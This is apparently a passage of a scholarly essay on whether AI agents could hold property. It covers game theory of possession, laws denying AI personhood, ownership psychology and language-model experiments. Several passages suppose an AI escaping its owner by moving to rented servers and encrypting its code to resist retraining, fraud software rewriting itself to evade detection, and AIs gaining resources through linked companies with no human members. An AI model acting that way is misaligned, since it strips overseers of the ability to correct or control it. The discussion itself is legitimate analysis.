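An AI model consists largely of weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and anyone with access to the file can copy them. By contrast, only one male at a time can keep a female baboon to himself. Pagano points out that one person's possession of a piece of knowledge does not stop others from possessing it. The struggle over possession that hawk–dove describes therefore cannot arise. Exclusive ownership has to come from law, which in Pagano's view creates the thing owned, a piece of knowledge that only one party may use. He is writing about intellectual property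 in general, but model weights fit the description.

Suppose a model is worth 10 to a company if no one else has it, and 4 to each company if two have it. A rival that copies the weights gains 4, while the developer loses 6 but still has the model. Recovering a stolen bicycle restores the owner's earlier position, but seizing a thief's hard drive may not, because the developer cannot tell whether it held the only stolen copy. Secrecy gives developers control of their weights in practice, but once the weights leak, developers depend on the law to stop others from using them. A possession convention could still protect the chips that a model runs on, because one company's use of a chip leaves less of it for anyone else.

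### A person and an AI agent competing for money

Suppose an AI agent has earned 4 and holds it in an account it can operate. Under present practice, the agent's owner can take the money at any time. An owner who left it there would give up 4 for nothing, unless the agent then did better work. A stranger who respected the agent's claim would achieve little, because the owner could still empty the account. So no person has much reason to depart from the practice while everyone else follows it.

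Even an AI that has some use for the money may hand it over because its developer trained it to, whereas an animal retreats because it would lose more by fighting. In evolution and ordinary learning, a strategy spreads because it benefits those who use it, but a developer training an AI reinforces whatever behaviour suits the developer, whether or not the AI benefits.

An intruder that yields only because fighting is too harmful and an agent trained to yield might respond differently if the payoffs changed. Suppose the prize is still worth 4, but the harm from losing a fight drops from 6 to 2. The intruder would now average 1 by fighting, so it would stop yielding. The trained agent might go on yielding. Its deference would then be steadier than the intruder's when payoffs change, but it would last only as long as developers continued to train for it. An agent's readiness to give things up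 is no evidence that it would be worse off if it refused.

The stability of treating AI as property therefore depends on what developers gain. Some developers have good reason to train agents to hold firm against outsiders, because customers want agents that bargain hard for them and don't give their money to whoever asks. But few customers would pay for an agent that held firm against them. As long as developers sell to people who want to keep what their agents earn, competition among developers supports the practice.

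People design AI systems and decide what goals they have, so they do not have to build any to which they would owe obligations. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson concludes that they should not. *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, by the law professor Liebman (2026), describes a related proposal by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger for a moratorium on all research that could produce sentient AI, which would prevent the question of its rights from arising.

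Bryson's argument works best if people make the choice together. In practice many developers choose separately, and one might profit from an agent with broad goals of its own even if everyone would be better off without such agents. Developers also do not always get the behaviour they train for. Alexander and Caviola (2026), a lawyer and a social scientist, think advanced agents would have their own goals and need money or computing power to pursue them. Training an agent not to mind its position also does not show that the position is fair, since the people who produced its contentment benefit from it.

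### A person and an AI system competing for control of the system

In hawk–dove, neither rival can change the other's strategy, but the owner of an AI system can often change the system's strategy by retraining it. Suppose control of the system is worth 4 to its owner, losing a fight has a payoff of −6, and retraining reduces the owner's payoff by 1. If the system resists, the owner gets −1 on average by fighting, 0 by letting go, and 3 by retraining. A convention under which owners give way to their AI systems therefore cannot last. It could last if retraining were impossible, because in the basic game a convention can be stable whichever side yields.

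Hume imagined people living among creatures too weak to resist them. An owner who can retrain an AI system is in much the same position as those people, so the system's subordination is not a convention in the strict sense.

But the owner must be able to reach the system. Fagan (2026) argues in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that a company whose AI had set up its own business could take over that business if the company had access to the code. The owner of a private server can also switch it off or remove its drives. If a system had moved to rented servers elsewhere and encrypted its code, its former owner might not be able to retrain it. The contest would then be more like hawk–dove, and the system might have a real chance of winning.

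Owners may also give up ownership voluntarily. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Fagan quotes, asks why anyone would own an AI and pay taxes on it when they could program it to serve them, renounce ownership and enjoy its services tax-free. A person who did this would gain by giving up ownership while everyone else kept owning their AIs. This threatens the practice more immediately than rebellion does, because it could happen even if AIs had no goals, as long as owners disliked paying tax.

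### AI with no traceable owner

Fagan, a law professor, gives the example of an automated newsletter that gathers stories from the web, emails them to subscribers and collects their payments. If all record of its owner disappeared, it would keep running as before. An AI system could become ownerless if its creator lost track of it, or if another AI system created it and it carried nothing to identify where it came from. Someone might also hide their connection to a system to avoid tax or liability for accidents. An ownerless tax-filing service that paid no tax could charge less than competitors that did.

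Fagan would apply accession, the rule that gives a calf to the owner of the cow, where the connection can still be traced. He imagines a company, Parent, whose AI system looks for inventions that could link existing patents. Parent tells the system to make a profit. Without Parent's knowledge, the system sets up a second business, Orphan, which sells medical software based on inventions it never passed on to Parent. Existing law would probably not let an AI set up such a business, but if it did, Fagan would give Orphan and its profits to Parent.

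Fagan concedes that the precedents are not a close fit. A newborn calf needs its mother and a crop needs its soil, but Orphan needs nothing more from Parent. He finds a better comparison in mixed goods, which go to whoever supplied the more valuable input, and he thinks Parent did so by creating the system. However, Hume suggested several ways to decide which part of a compound thing is more important, and one of them, which part has the more separate and independent existence, would favour Orphan.

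Fagan uses economics to decide between them. He argues that Parent will invest less in such systems if it cannot keep what they produce, whereas Orphan would exploit the inventions with the same code whoever owned it. This assumes that ownership would not affect how Orphan behaves. If AI agents worked better when they could keep what they earned, Orphan's incentives would matter as well as Parent's, and dividing the profits might produce more for everyone. Fagan rejects division because he thinks only full ownership gives Parent a reason to invest fully.

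When nobody can trace the software's owner, Fagan would assign it based on where it is. If it is on a private server that only one company uses, that company gets it, much as a landowner may have a claim to a wild animal caught on enclosed land. If it is on a commercial cloud, it goes to the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody of it, as Roman law gave a thing that belonged to nobody to its first taker. The cloud company has no special claim because it did nothing to attract the software and has no more reason than anyone else to improve it.

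Decrypted access has the advantage that others can verify it, like the mortal wound the court wanted in *Pierson v. Post*. A finder who has no use for the software can sell it to someone who does. The rule would require changing the law, which now prohibits breaking into cloud accounts. It would also encourage races that waste the losers' effort. Fagan accepts this if the benefit of bringing the software under control outweighs this waste.

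Some software, such as a system that commits fraud and keeps rewriting its code to avoid detection, could be expensive to find and worth nothing to the finder. Fagan proposes that governments or charities pay a bounty in such cases. He opposes making the government the automatic owner, because a legal claim would not give it control of the software, and without rivals it would have little reason to act quickly.

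Copying is a problem for this scheme too. Fagan treats control of the code as something one either has or lacks, but two finders could each decrypt a copy while other copies kept running elsewhere. Capturing one copy would not give a finder control of the rest, and only the law could give that finder an exclusive right to them.

The scheme also assumes that creators do not expect to lose their systems. In Fagan's example, a system is worth 100 and costs 91 to build. A creator who foresaw a 10% chance of losing it would value it at 90 and not build it, but one who never considered the possibility would build it. Fagan therefore thinks giving accidentally lost systems to finders does not discourage anyone from building them. If such losses became common, creators would come to expect them. Returning a system to anyone who could later prove a connection to it would then encourage more building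 than letting the finder keep it.

Under both of Fagan's rules, the claimants are always people or companies. A system that escapes its owner does not come to own itself, and anyone able to catch it may take it. Fagan considers making such systems legal persons, so that they could pay taxes and answer for accidents themselves. He objects that they could evade taxes and liability by creating untraceable systems of their own. Human owners can do the same, so this is a reason to make systems easier to trace, whether their owners are humans or other AI systems.

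### How recognition locks in

An AI agent that nobody could catch would still own nothing unless other people honoured its claim. Pagano, following the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, treats one party's right and another party's duty as the same relation seen from two sides. An agent's title to 100 dollars would consist of other people's duties to leave the money alone. If only one person accepted that duty, the agent would gain very little.

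Suppose a shopkeeper is deciding whether to treat the money in an agent's account as the agent's own. Doing so lowers her payoff by 4, because she has to check the account and give up any chance of a better deal with the agent's owner. In return she gets a customer that can keep its promises, but only if other people also leave the agent's money alone. Suppose this benefit is 10s, where s is the share of people who honour the agent's title. She then gets 10s − 4 by honouring the title and 0 by ignoring it.

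If one person in ten honours the title, the shopkeeper loses 3 by joining them. If six in ten do, she gains 2. She breaks even at four in ten. Below that share, people who honour the title do better to stop, so the share falls to zero. Above it, people who ignore the title do better to start honouring it, so the share rises until everyone does and each gets 6. Both outcomes are stable, so the present practice could last even if the shopkeeper and everyone like her would be better off under the other one.

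These numbers are only illustrative, and they leave out the agent's owner, who would lose the money and have good reason to object. But they do show why a few scattered sympathisers could not change the practice. People who deal mainly with one another have a better chance of changing it. If half of a person's dealings are with people who honour the title and half are with people who ignore it, she gains 1 by honouring it, however small her group is compared with the whole population.

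The law can move the threshold. If courts protected the agent's account, the shopkeeper would have less to check, and the threshold would fall to 20% if the cost fell to 2. If courts refused to hear disputes over the account, honouring the title would be riskier, and the threshold would rise to 70% if the cost rose to 7.

### Laws that deny AI personhood

An AI system cannot legally own property unless it is a legal person. Liebman knows of no court or government that has recognised one as a legal person, except perhaps Saudi Arabia, which announced in 2017, probably as a publicity stunt, that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen. US courts have decided that an AI system cannot hold the copyright in what it creates or be the inventor on a patent. In 2017 the European Parliament raised the possibility of making advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused.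 According to Ehrett's *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026), the idea provoked a backlash and has not reappeared in the Parliament's later resolutions.

Some US states have tried to prevent AI from ever becoming a person under their law. Alexander and Caviola counted such bills in 12 states between 2022 and September 2026, and four had become law. The table lists those four and two proposals.

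| State | Status | What it does or would do |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | In force since July 2022 | Forbids granting personhood to AI |
| North Dakota | Enacted in 2023 | Excludes AI from the general definition of "person" |
| Utah | In force since May 2024 | Forbids public bodies, including courts, to grant or recognise AI personhood |
| Tennessee | Enacted in 2026 | Excludes AI, software and machines from the general definition of "person" |
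| Ohio | Stalled in committee as of June 2026 | Would deny AI personhood and bar it from owning property |
| Kentucky | Proposed in September 2026 | Would deny AI personhood and stop people from using AI as a shield from criminal liability |

AI was a minor concern in the first of these laws. The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022) also covers nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". Its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, said the farming industry had alerted her to the issue because it feared that personhood for animals would interfere with its business. She admitted that nobody was seeking personhood for nonhumans in Idaho and called her bill "proactive". As evidence about AI, she cited a planned brothel in Texas and said its robots were about to get workers' rights.

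Liebman recounts this history and describes an early drafting problem. The first version of the bill denied personhood to "animals", which include human beings, and to inanimate objects, which might include corporations. Nichols came back within a week with a version that said "nonhuman animals" and protected the companies and other organisations that Idaho already recognised.

Utah's law is more detailed. The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) denies legal personhood to AI, along with plants, weather and atmospheric gases. The same chapter defines legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations of either an individual or a person other than an individual (Utah Legislature, 2024), so the ban covers the kind of status a company has as well as the kind a human has. The definition leaves unclear whether a single right, such as the right to hold a bank account, would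 count as personhood. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) challenges the law as vague and unconstitutional.

North Dakota's law is harder to classify. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* originally prohibited granting personhood to AI, but legislators replaced the prohibition with a definition of "person" that excludes AI. Alexander and Caviola count this as a ban. Liebman does not, because the definition only guides the reading of other statutes. Forrest and Caravello explain in *The Personhood Predicament* that Tennessee's law also relies on a definition.

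Ohio's House Bill 469 deals with property most directly. It would bar AI systems from owning or controlling property, serving as company directors or marrying. It would also declare that AI is not conscious and make the owner or user responsible for any harm the AI caused. Forrest and Caravello described the bill in June 2026 as seemingly dead, and it was not among the four laws that Alexander and Caviola counted in September. The Kentucky proposal comes from Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic state representative (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

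### Arguments for and against the bans

Supporters of Idaho's bill defended it partly as protecting property owners. In *House Bill 720*, an analysis for the Idaho Freedom Foundation, Miller (2022) described property rights as among the most fundamental rights, including the right to own and control animals, natural resources and technology. This argument may appeal to owners, but it is based on the assumption that AI should be property.

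A better argument for the bans is that they keep people accountable. Ehrett expects personhood to protect AI companies from liability for harm their systems cause and to strengthen developers' political power. Forrest and Caravello point out that under Ohio's bill, nobody could limit their liability by transferring property to an AI.

A single company could also create a very large number of AI persons. Alexander and Caviola, who oppose the bans, accept that this might concentrate political power in the company if AI persons could vote. They also accept that a highly capable AI could use property and contracts to accumulate wealth at everyone else's expense, though they think it might do this even without legal status.

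In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that human-like rights require consciousness, which they think the architecture of current AI makes unlikely. They add that even if today's systems were conscious, it would be the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, partly because the systems increasingly work as swarms. But companies own property without being conscious, so this argument doesn't rule out giving AI a similar status. Hoel and Aguirre warn separately that such a status could lead to people losing control of AI.

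Alexander and Caviola think the bans are premature. An agent with goals of its own might obey the law to protect its money or its access to computing power, and a court could punish it by taking these away. An agent that owns nothing has less to lose, much like Grafen's animals without territories. Liebman adds that an AI would probably need the right to own property for courts to make it pay for the harm it caused.

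These benefits are uncertain. Alexander and Caviola themselves say much more work is needed to find out whether legal incentives would influence an AI system's behaviour. The example of companies gives only limited support, because fines on a company work through the people in it, who fear prison, lawsuits or angry shareholders.

Alexander and Caviola would prefer narrower laws against specific dangers, such as a ban on AI voting or on AI access to bank accounts or the stock market. A ban on bank accounts would make it hard for an AI to own money but would not rule out other forms of legal status. Forrest, a former federal judge, would rather wait. She regards personhood as a legal tool, and legislatures have expanded corporations' rights over time without treating corporations as human.

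Liebman objects that the bans do not fit how lawyers understand personhood. On the dominant theory, a legal person is anything that has legal rights or duties, and corporations, ships and cities already qualify. When an Idaho senator asked why corporations should be persons if other nonhumans could not be, Nichols replied only that her bill would not affect corporations. Liebman concludes that such laws express a political judgement about who should matter. That weakens the claim that the laws merely state what a person is. But legislators are entitled to make political judgements, and the argument from accountability does not depend on any theory of personhood.

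For now the bans change little, because AI systems had no rights to lose. Alexander and Caviola think the bans' main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI persons. This could matter if recognition has a threshold. A prominent ruling could lead many people to expect, all at once, that others would honour an AI's title, and that could push the share past 40% when gradual persuasion could not. Utah's ban blocks that route by binding the courts. Private parties could still respect what an AI agent holds, as the villagers on Sugden's beach respected a marked pile of driftwood, but they would have no court to settle their disputes.

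## How people and AI systems judge what is owned

The villagers on Sugden's beach did not need a court to decide who owned the driftwood, because they all knew that two stones on a pile meant someone had claimed it. People could respect an AI agent's holdings in the same way only if people and agents interpreted the signs of ownership alike. People would also have to see the agent as a possible owner, not just as something to own.

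### What people think can be owned

In experiments published in 2016, the psychologists Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman had American adults read stories in which someone paid for or created a human, an alien, a robot or a human-like biological creature. Participants were less likely to say that the buyer or creator owned the being if the story described it as autonomous, and this was true of robots as well as humans.

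Starmans and Friedman (2023), in *Why Children Believe They Are Owned*, explain what the earlier stories meant by autonomy. An autonomous man could make his own decisions, choose between his own desires and other people's instructions, and usually had to answer for what he did. Sophisticated intelligence, a wide range of emotions and the use of language made no difference to whether participants thought he had an owner. If people judge AI the same way, a system will not seem less ownable just because it becomes cleverer or talks more like a person. An agent that worked alone for days but always did what its owner asked would not count as autonomous in this sense.

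Participants were more likely to say that a man had an owner if he lacked autonomy, but they did not find it more acceptable to try to own him. People who say that a company owns its AI system may likewise be describing the arrangement without approving of it.

In their 2023 experiments, Starmans and Friedman showed pictures of people and animals to 101 American adults and 104 children aged four to seven, and asked whether anyone owned each person or animal. The table gives the share of "yes" answers.

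| Picture | Adults' answers | Children's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic animals | 96% | 88% |
| Wild animals | 9% | 34% |
| Human children | 35% | 69% |
| Human adults | 11% | 48% |

The answers about animals may simply reflect knowledge, since most hamsters have owners and most deer do not. Such knowledge cannot explain why so many children thought that children have owners. In a second experiment, children said in 86% of answers that parents own their sons and daughters, but in only 28% that teachers own their pupils. In a third experiment, children were less likely to see a child as owned if the child made decisions against the parents' authority.

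Control affects these judgements too. Starmans and Friedman cite a study in which children aged five to eight thought that an animal in someone's yard had an owner only if it was caged or trapped. Hume made a similar point about the boar in a snare. An AI system on a private server that its owner can switch off is like the caged animal, while one that has moved to rented servers elsewhere is more like an animal that can leave.

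Something that nobody can own is not necessarily an owner, and wild animals own nothing. There is more support for AI agents as owners in research on young children, who think that robots can own things but inanimate objects cannot. They also think that people stop owning things when they are asleep, tied up or in a coma. Starmans and Friedman suggest that children may think an owner must be able to actively control the thing. An AI agent that can spend the money in an account would meet that requirement, although the requirement is closer to possession than to property.

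### Moral standing or autonomy

In *Ownership psychology as a cognitive adaptation*, Boyer (2022) traces ideas about ownership to two mental systems. One handles competition for resources, as it does in many other species, and the other handles cooperation that benefits both sides, such as sharing and trade. Together they pick up cues and produce thoughts like "this is hers". According to *Ownership* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Boyer applies this account even to things people do not regard as truly owned, such as an occupied train seat.

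Boyer uses the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests people think they must take into account, to explain why people now refuse to treat one another as property. On this view, people turned against slavery as they widened the circle to include the enslaved. Competition cannot explain the change, because people have often competed for control of other people. In *Autonomy, the moral circle, and the limits of ownership*, Starmans (2023) proposes that specific mental capacities, especially autonomy, matter more than the moral circle. In this account, people see an autonomous being as owning itself, which rules out any other owner.

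Pets are a problem for Boyer's explanation because many people care a great deal about their dogs, yet nearly everyone thinks dogs have owners. Autonomy explains this better, but not why adults said a human child had an owner in only 35% of answers, compared with 96% for domestic animals. Starmans and Friedman suggest that a taboo against owning any human may make adults reluctant to say a child has an owner. Children's membership of the moral circle could also explain the low figure, so each theory may explain part of the pattern.

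The two theories make different predictions about AI. People might grow fond of a companion chatbot that does whatever its developer decides. It could then enter the moral circle without becoming autonomous, so Boyer's theory predicts that people would be reluctant to call it property, while Starmans's predicts that they would not. The predictions are reversed for a trading agent that chose its own goals and ignored instructions, but that nobody cared about. Responses to the 2016 stories about robots favour Starmans's theory, although readers may react differently to a real system whose owner is a company they know.

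Boyer explains more ordinary cases by proposing that people track cues to how strongly others are motivated to compete for a thing. Friedman (2023), in *Ownership and Willingness to Compete for Resources*, objects that this explanation may predict the wrong intuitions and that tracking these cues may demand too much mental effort. Sugden's account avoids the second problem because his conventions rely on cues that anyone can see at a glance.

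### How models divide a disputed thing

Language models learned from text written by people with strong views about what belongs to whom, although the models did not evolve to compete for territory. *Who Owns That?* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the judgements of 24 model configurations with those of 108 people recruited in China. Each person and configuration judged the same 42 disputes, dividing 100 points among the claimants in each and giving more points to stronger claims. Each configuration answered five times.

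To compare two answers, the researchers calculated what share of the points would have to move to make them identical. If one answer gives a finder all 100 points and another gives the finder 60, 40 points have to move and the similarity is 0.6. The average similarity was 0.700 between two people and 0.698 between a person and a model. By this measure, people disagreed with models about as much as they disagreed with one another. Models agreed with one another more, with an average of 0.829.

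Models also split ownership more evenly than people do. Xiao and colleagues scored evenness from 0, when one claimant gets everything, to 1, when all claimants get equal shares. Models averaged 0.788 and people averaged 0.506. With two claimants, those scores correspond to splits of about 76 to 24 and 89 to 11.

If models agreed, agents built on different models could more easily follow a common rule. The even splits need not prevent this, because an agent could always yield to whichever claimant had more than half the points. But that rule works only if everyone ranks the same claimant first, and in one of the disputes they did not.

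In that dispute, someone searching a public beach digs a piece of amber out of the wet sand, but a wave carries it off before he can pick it up. Someone else, who knows nothing of this, finds it nearby and takes it. People typically gave all 100 points to the second finder. The models formed two groups, one typically giving the second finder 70 points and the other 40. People's answers resemble the ruling in *Pierson v. Post*, which held that pursuing a fox was not enough to own it. The models gave more credit than people did to the first finder, who had uncovered the amber but never held it, and one group rated his claim as the stronger one.

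A disagreement like this could start the kind of fight a convention is supposed to prevent. If an agent acting for the first finder judged as the second group did, it would press a claim most people would expect it to drop. Both sides would then consider themselves the owner, like the damselflies that Marden and Waage made residents of the same territory.

In another dispute, however, models gave possession more weight than people did. One person inherits a remote cottage and keeps the documents, while another, believing it abandoned, lives there for many years and repairs it. The neighbours come to see the occupant as the owner. The typical human answer was 89 points for the heir, while the typical model answer was 45, which slightly favoured the occupant. People seem to have let possession decide who owned the amber, which had no earlier owner, but not let it override an existing title.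 Models applied both rules less strictly.

Public recognition may explain part of the difference. Across related disputes, the models' allocation to a later holder was 16 points higher when other people regarded that holder as the owner, while the human allocation was about 4 points lower. The disputes differed in other ways too, so recognition may not be the cause. If it is, AI agents could respond more strongly than people once others began honouring an AI's title, which would affect whether recognition spreads.

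Models and people also disagreed about a dispute over a companion robot. One of the people claiming the robot had cared for it, and models gave this caregiver more than people did. When the dispute was over a plant, people gave the caregiver about 11 points more than they had for the robot, while models gave about 4 points less. Xiao and colleagues suggest that models may treat the robot as more like a living thing than the plant, and that people do the reverse. But the robot was only the object of the dispute, so the result does not show whether models would treat a robot as capable of owning anything.

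People split into distinct camps in 14 of the 42 disputes. The models agreed on a single view in 11 of those and gave scattered answers in the other three. In a dispute over a phone number mistakenly reassigned to a new user, human camps gave the original user 0, 50 or 100 points, while the typical model answer was 25, which would satisfy none of the camps. In a dispute over a sword forged from someone else's iron, one human camp gave the maker 14 points and the other gave 70, and the models' answers were in line with the second camp's.

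Xiao and colleagues point out that these are stated judgements, and nobody has tested whether they guide what the models do. An agent that gives the first finder 60 points on a questionnaire might still leave the amber alone. The participants all came from China, and most of the disputes concerned everyday objects rather than the money or computing power an AI agent might want. Xiao and colleagues also did not ask how people judge a claim made by an AI. Every claimant in the published examples is a person, a company or a team.

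### Whether agents form conventions unaided

Agents that start with different views might still settle on a common rule by interacting. In 2025, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli found that language-model agents came to use the same names after repeated encounters in pairs.

Any agent could meet any other in those experiments, but in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) put 16 agents in fixed networks where each could meet only three neighbours. In every round, two linked agents each chose one of ten letters, gaining 100 points each if the letters matched and losing 50 each if they did not. The researchers used eight networks and let agents remember their last two, five or ten encounters, in 432 runs of 1,600 rounds each. In 2,000 trials without memory, the model chose the ten letters about equally often, so any convention that formed later came from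 the encounters.

A longer memory slowed the population's progress towards a stable pattern in decentralised networks, where only a few steps separate any two agents. In centralised networks, where agents cluster into groups, it made the population settle faster, but different groups often used different letters. Agents inside a close group coordinated well, while those linking groups did worse.

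A possession rule could split in the same way. If one company's agents dealt mainly with each other, they might learn to treat a reserved block of computing time as taken, while another company's agents treated it as free until someone used it. Each rule would work within its own group but fail when the two groups dealt with each other, much as people in Chicago and New York interpret a chair in a cleared parking space differently.

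Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also asked whether the agents repeated whatever had worked best for them, or predicted their partner's next letter from partners' recent choices and tried to match it. Under the second rule, a letter has an expected score of 100b − 50(1 − b) points, where b is the share of remembered encounters in which the partner chose it.

Suppose an agent remembers five encounters in which its partners chose M three times and P twice. M is worth 40 points and P only 10, so an agent that chooses by predicting its partner's move would pick M. Suppose also that the agent had tried P once and succeeded, and M twice and succeeded once. An agent that repeats what worked would pick P, because P had earned an average of 100 points and M only 25. The language-model agents' choices fitted prediction better than repeating what worked.

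This is encouraging for a possession convention, because Sugden's people also act on what they expect others to do. In hawk–dove with V = 4 and C = 6, an agent does better to yield when it expects its opponent to fight more than two-thirds of the time. If the owners it remembers have nearly always fought, it will yield to the next one. But to learn this, it must remember who held the prize. The agents in the naming experiments remembered only the two players' choices and whether they matched, so they could not have learned a rule about owners.

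The naming game also involves no conflict of interest. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (*Behavior is Not Enough*, 2026) tested agents whose interests did conflict. In each of 20 rounds, 12 agents in groups of four received 10 tokens each and decided how many to put into their group's pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the four. Each agent ended with 16 tokens if all four gave everything, but an agent that gave nothing while the other three gave everything ended with 22.

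The researchers argue that steady cooperation in such a game doesn't prove that a norm exists, because agents may only be imitating each other or seeking favourable treatment. They therefore asked each agent in private what contribution was typical and what was proper. Answers to both questions grew more alike over time, although the agents agreed more about what was typical. On average, an agent that had given one token less than it considered proper gave about 0.2 tokens more in the next round. One of the four models, GPT-4o-mini, did not show this effect.

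That pattern resembles the step in Sugden's account where an expectation becomes an obligation, but the experimenters helped produce it. They added each agent's answers to its later instructions, and this alone raised average contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens, depending on the model. Agents may therefore act more as if a norm binds them when someone asks them to state it. All four models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

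### Playing chicken without an owner

Several researchers have given language models the hawk–dove game itself, sometimes under the names "chicken" or "snowdrift". The largest test with published numbers is in *GT-HarmBench*, by Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), who wrote 379 chicken scenarios about dangerous situations and had 15 models play them. On average, the models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 77% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus did best, at 92%, and the small model Qwen3 8B did worst, at 36%.

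These figures do not measure how often the models yielded. In chicken, the total is often the same whether both sides yield or only one does. With V = 4 and C = 6, for instance, both outcomes total 4, while a fight totals −2. A high score therefore means a model mostly avoided fights, but not that it had a rule for deciding who got the prize.

Results from another game in the same benchmark suggest that models have trouble with that second task. In the "battle of the sexes", two players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones, so one has to give way. The models succeeded in only 47% of these scenarios, about the same as tossing coins, compared with 80% when both players' preferences matched. A shared cue for who should give way could help, and possession is an obvious candidate. However, Cobben and colleagues used only symmetric games, so that differences between the players'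 roles would not complicate the results.

*Towards Logically Sound Natural Language Reasoning with Logic-Enhanced Language Model Agents* (2024) also uses a symmetric version, in which nothing in the payoffs marks either player as the owner. Two doves get 3 each, a hawk that meets a dove gets 5 and the dove gets 1, and two hawks get nothing. Players who could not tell each other apart would again settle at playing hawk two times in three.

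Possession would change how the game is described but not its payoffs, and models are sensitive to descriptions. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of 15 studies, lists one by Lorè and Heydari in which the choices of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 in snowdrift and similar games depended on how the experimenters framed the situation. This sensitivity could help models adopt a possession convention, but it could also make the convention fragile if an agent yielded to a possessor described as "the current holder" but not to one described as "the account that has the funds".

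The review also found that models tend to be fairer or more cooperative than people in bargaining and cooperation games, consistent with the even splits that Xiao and colleagues observed. An agent that behaved this way in hawk–dove would, like a dove, share a prize it owned even with an opponent that was ready to leave.

None of these experiments tests possession as the cue. Researchers could test it directly by repeating the student experiment by Fabbri and colleagues with AI agents, comparing the effect of holding a randomly assigned token with that of a randomly assigned colour. If holders fought more often than their opponents and the colours had no such effect, the agents would be responding to possession. The test would not show whether the agents had worked out the rule by playing or had learned it from human writing about property.

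## How AI agents could come to hold protected resources

Even if people and AI agents came to read possession in the same way, an agent's holdings would be safe only if others had a reason to leave them alone. The theory of ownership conventions suggests four conditions:

1. Others can tell that the AI is the holder.
2. Anyone who takes the resource loses more than they gain.
3. The AI is sometimes on the winning side of the rule.
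4. Enough others honour the AI's title.

Rivals fight when each believes it is the owner, so an agent's claim must be visible to prevent fights. An agent that cannot fight also needs a substitute for C, the harm that makes an intruder yield, such as lost trade or a fine. Suppose the agent holds 4 units of money. A thief who would have gained 1 unit from each later trade with the agent loses overall if the theft prevents more than four trades. If a court catches thieves half the time and makes them return the money, they lose on average when the fine is above 4 units.

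An agent that always loses under a rule gains nothing from it, so it has little reason to respect what other people hold. A title is also of little use when few people honour it. The shopkeeper, for example, did better by ignoring an agent's title until four in ten people honoured it.

The table compares four possible routes to holding resources.

| Route | Can others tell? | Does taking fail to pay? | Does the AI sometimes win? | Do enough others honour its title? |
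|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fund left by the owner | They see the owner's account | For strangers, yes; for the owner, not always | Against strangers only | They honour the owner's title |
| A cryptocurrency wallet | They see the wallet, not who controls it | Only while the key is secret | Yes | Only within the currency's network |
| A company run by an AI | They see the company | Yes, where courts protect it | Yes, unless human owners step in | Yes, as the company's title |
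| A statute | Yes, with a public register | Yes, if courts enforce it | Yes, while the statute lasts | Probably, if people expect it to last |

### Holding by the owner's leave

Roman law did not let slaves own anything, but some ran businesses and built up savings through the peculium, a fund that a master let a slave manage. The master legally owned the fund and could take it back. In practice masters often left it alone, and some slaves saved enough to buy their freedom with money that was already legally the master's. This made sense for a master if the hope of freedom made the slave work harder.

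A company could treat an AI agent in the same way, letting it keep part of its earnings to spend on its own goals. Suppose an agent earns 4 a month, but 6 if it may keep 1. The owner then gets 5 a month instead of 4. If the agent saves its share, it has a fund of 12 after a year. If the owner seizes the fund and the agent goes back to earning 4, the owner gains 12 at once and loses 1 in every later month. Seizing the fund therefore pays if the owner expects to use the agent for less than another year. The fund becomes less safe as it grows, and it is also less safe because AI companies replace their models often.

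This also assumes an agent that has goals of its own and works better when it can pursue them. An owner might prefer to retrain such an agent. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, doubt that companies would give obsolete, badly behaved systems their own bank accounts unless the law required it.

Freedom would also benefit an AI system less than it benefited a Roman slave, who could own property once freed. A system released by its owner would have no rights, and under Fagan's proposal whoever caught it could keep it.

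### Control of a wallet

An AI agent with a cryptocurrency wallet can spend what is in it without anyone's permission. Each wallet has a private key, a long secret number, and the computers that maintain the currency's ledger accept any transfer with a valid signature from that key, whether a person or a program signed it. Control of the money therefore depends on who has the key, not on the labels "human" and "AI", and an agent with the only copy has possession in Hume's sense.

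A thief cannot take the money without the key, but one who has the key can take everything without a fight, which makes C zero. Most agents run on somebody else's computer, and whoever operates it may be able to copy the key. Some wallets require several keys for each transfer, but this helps little if the agent keeps them all on the same machine.

Others would also struggle to tell that the AI was the holder. The ledger is usually public and shows what each wallet contains, but not who owns the wallet. An agent can sign a message to prove that it has the key, but it cannot prove that no person has a copy.

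Outside the currency's network, the agent possesses its money but has no legal title to it. It cannot sue a thief, or a seller who takes its money and delivers nothing. Such a seller risks losing only the agent's future business, so a wallet is better suited to small, repeated purchases, such as computing time by the hour, than to large ones.

### A company or trust around an AI

People already respect companies' property, so an AI that controlled a company would not need to be recognised as an owner itself. According to *Algorithmic Entities* (2021), a program can lawfully have sole control of an American limited liability company (LLC), and of most other types of legal entity in most countries.

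Yampolskiy (2018), in *Could an artificial intelligence be considered a person under the law?*, reports an argument that AI agents could come to hold protected resources without new legislation. Someone sets up two LLCs, puts an AI system in charge of each, makes each company a member of the other, and then withdraws from both. That leaves two companies with no human members, each controlled by the other's AI. The bans on AI personhood in four US states might not prevent this, because the company, not the AI, would be the legal person.

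Lawmakers may provide a simpler way for AI agents to hold resources. Hoel and Aguirre report that Delaware is exploring a legal entity, similar to a single-member LLC, that an AI agent would run by itself. Under other proposals, people would own a company that AIs run. Those owners could replace the AI or pay the company's money out to themselves, so the AI would hold the money only with their permission, much as a slave held a peculium. If the company had no human owners, the AI's claim to the money would hold against everyone except the state.

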